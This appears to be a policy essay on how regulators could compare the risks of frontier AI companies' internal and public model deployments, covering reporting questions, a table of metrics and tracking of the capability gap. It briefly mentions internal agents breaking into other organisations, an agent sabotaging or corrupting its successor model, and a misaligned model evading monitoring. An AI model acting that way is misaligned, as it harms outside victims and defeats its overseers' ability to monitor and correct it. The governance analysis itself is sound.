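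Rules that are stricter about release than about internal use give a company a reason to keep its best model internal. AI Futures Notes raises this concern about SB 53, RAISE and the EU Act, and suggests that liability for harm could have the same effect, because internal use does no direct harm. The liability point is weaker now that California is suing OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened after the post appeared. A company whose internal agents break into other organisations can face legal costs too, but sabotage of a successor model would leave no outside victim to sue.

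The reporting duties probably have little effect on the capability gap, because the companies already write such reports. A power to block release would affect the gap much more. A government that wants that power should take the power to block internal use at the same time, as Amodei's principles would allow.

### The data a comparison needs

No law specifies which facts about internal use a company must report. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. They cover models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or the generation of training data, even if customers can also use those models. They would start with four:

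1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
2. How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and by what method?

The answer to the second question measures the capability gap, and the fourth question is directly relevant to whether an agent could corrupt its successor. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, because internal systems have no release date to prompt one. Public versions could be brief, and the details could go to regulators or trusted evaluators, because a full account of the monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues also warn that publishing the share of computing power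 a company devotes to internal AI could push rivals to race.

Their questions suit an inspector better than someone comparing internal with public use. They considered asking how many internal deployments are active at one time and for how long, but gave those questions lower priority. A comparison needs these measures of exposure to turn incident counts into rates. A fair comparison would need roughly the following from each company.

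| Quantity | Public deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Users and hours of conversation, by type of use | Agent-hours, by level of permission |
| Rate of harm | Share of users flagged, with the detector's error rates | Incidents under a common definition, including those the company stopped |
| Severity | Injuries, losses and number of victims | Harm to outsiders, and time before a person stepped in |
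| Baseline | Outcomes for similar people who don't use the product | Incidents caused by staff doing the same work without agents |
| Capability gap | Scores of the best public model | Scores of the best internal model on the same tests |

Companies already hold much of this information. OpenAI presumably has some estimate of its distress detector's errors, and Anthropic counts its agents' actions and how many of them it blocks. The public baseline is the hardest to obtain, because it requires trials or medical records that no AI company holds.

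A common scale would help with the last row. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could use to compare their models, and OpenAI published its own internal figures even though this helps competitors. If every company reported the scores of its best public and best internal models, outsiders could track the gap between them each quarter. However, Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at scores of 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

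Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily check such reports, and that a company could understate its risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a false statement stays on record and could later embarrass the company. This deterrent works only if the truth emerges, which is less likely for internal use than for a product with a billion users. Evaluators with direct access, as in METR's Frontier Risk Report, are a better check. Incident counts are the easiest place to start, since a regulator that receives the full list of incidents can compare it with what the company publishes.
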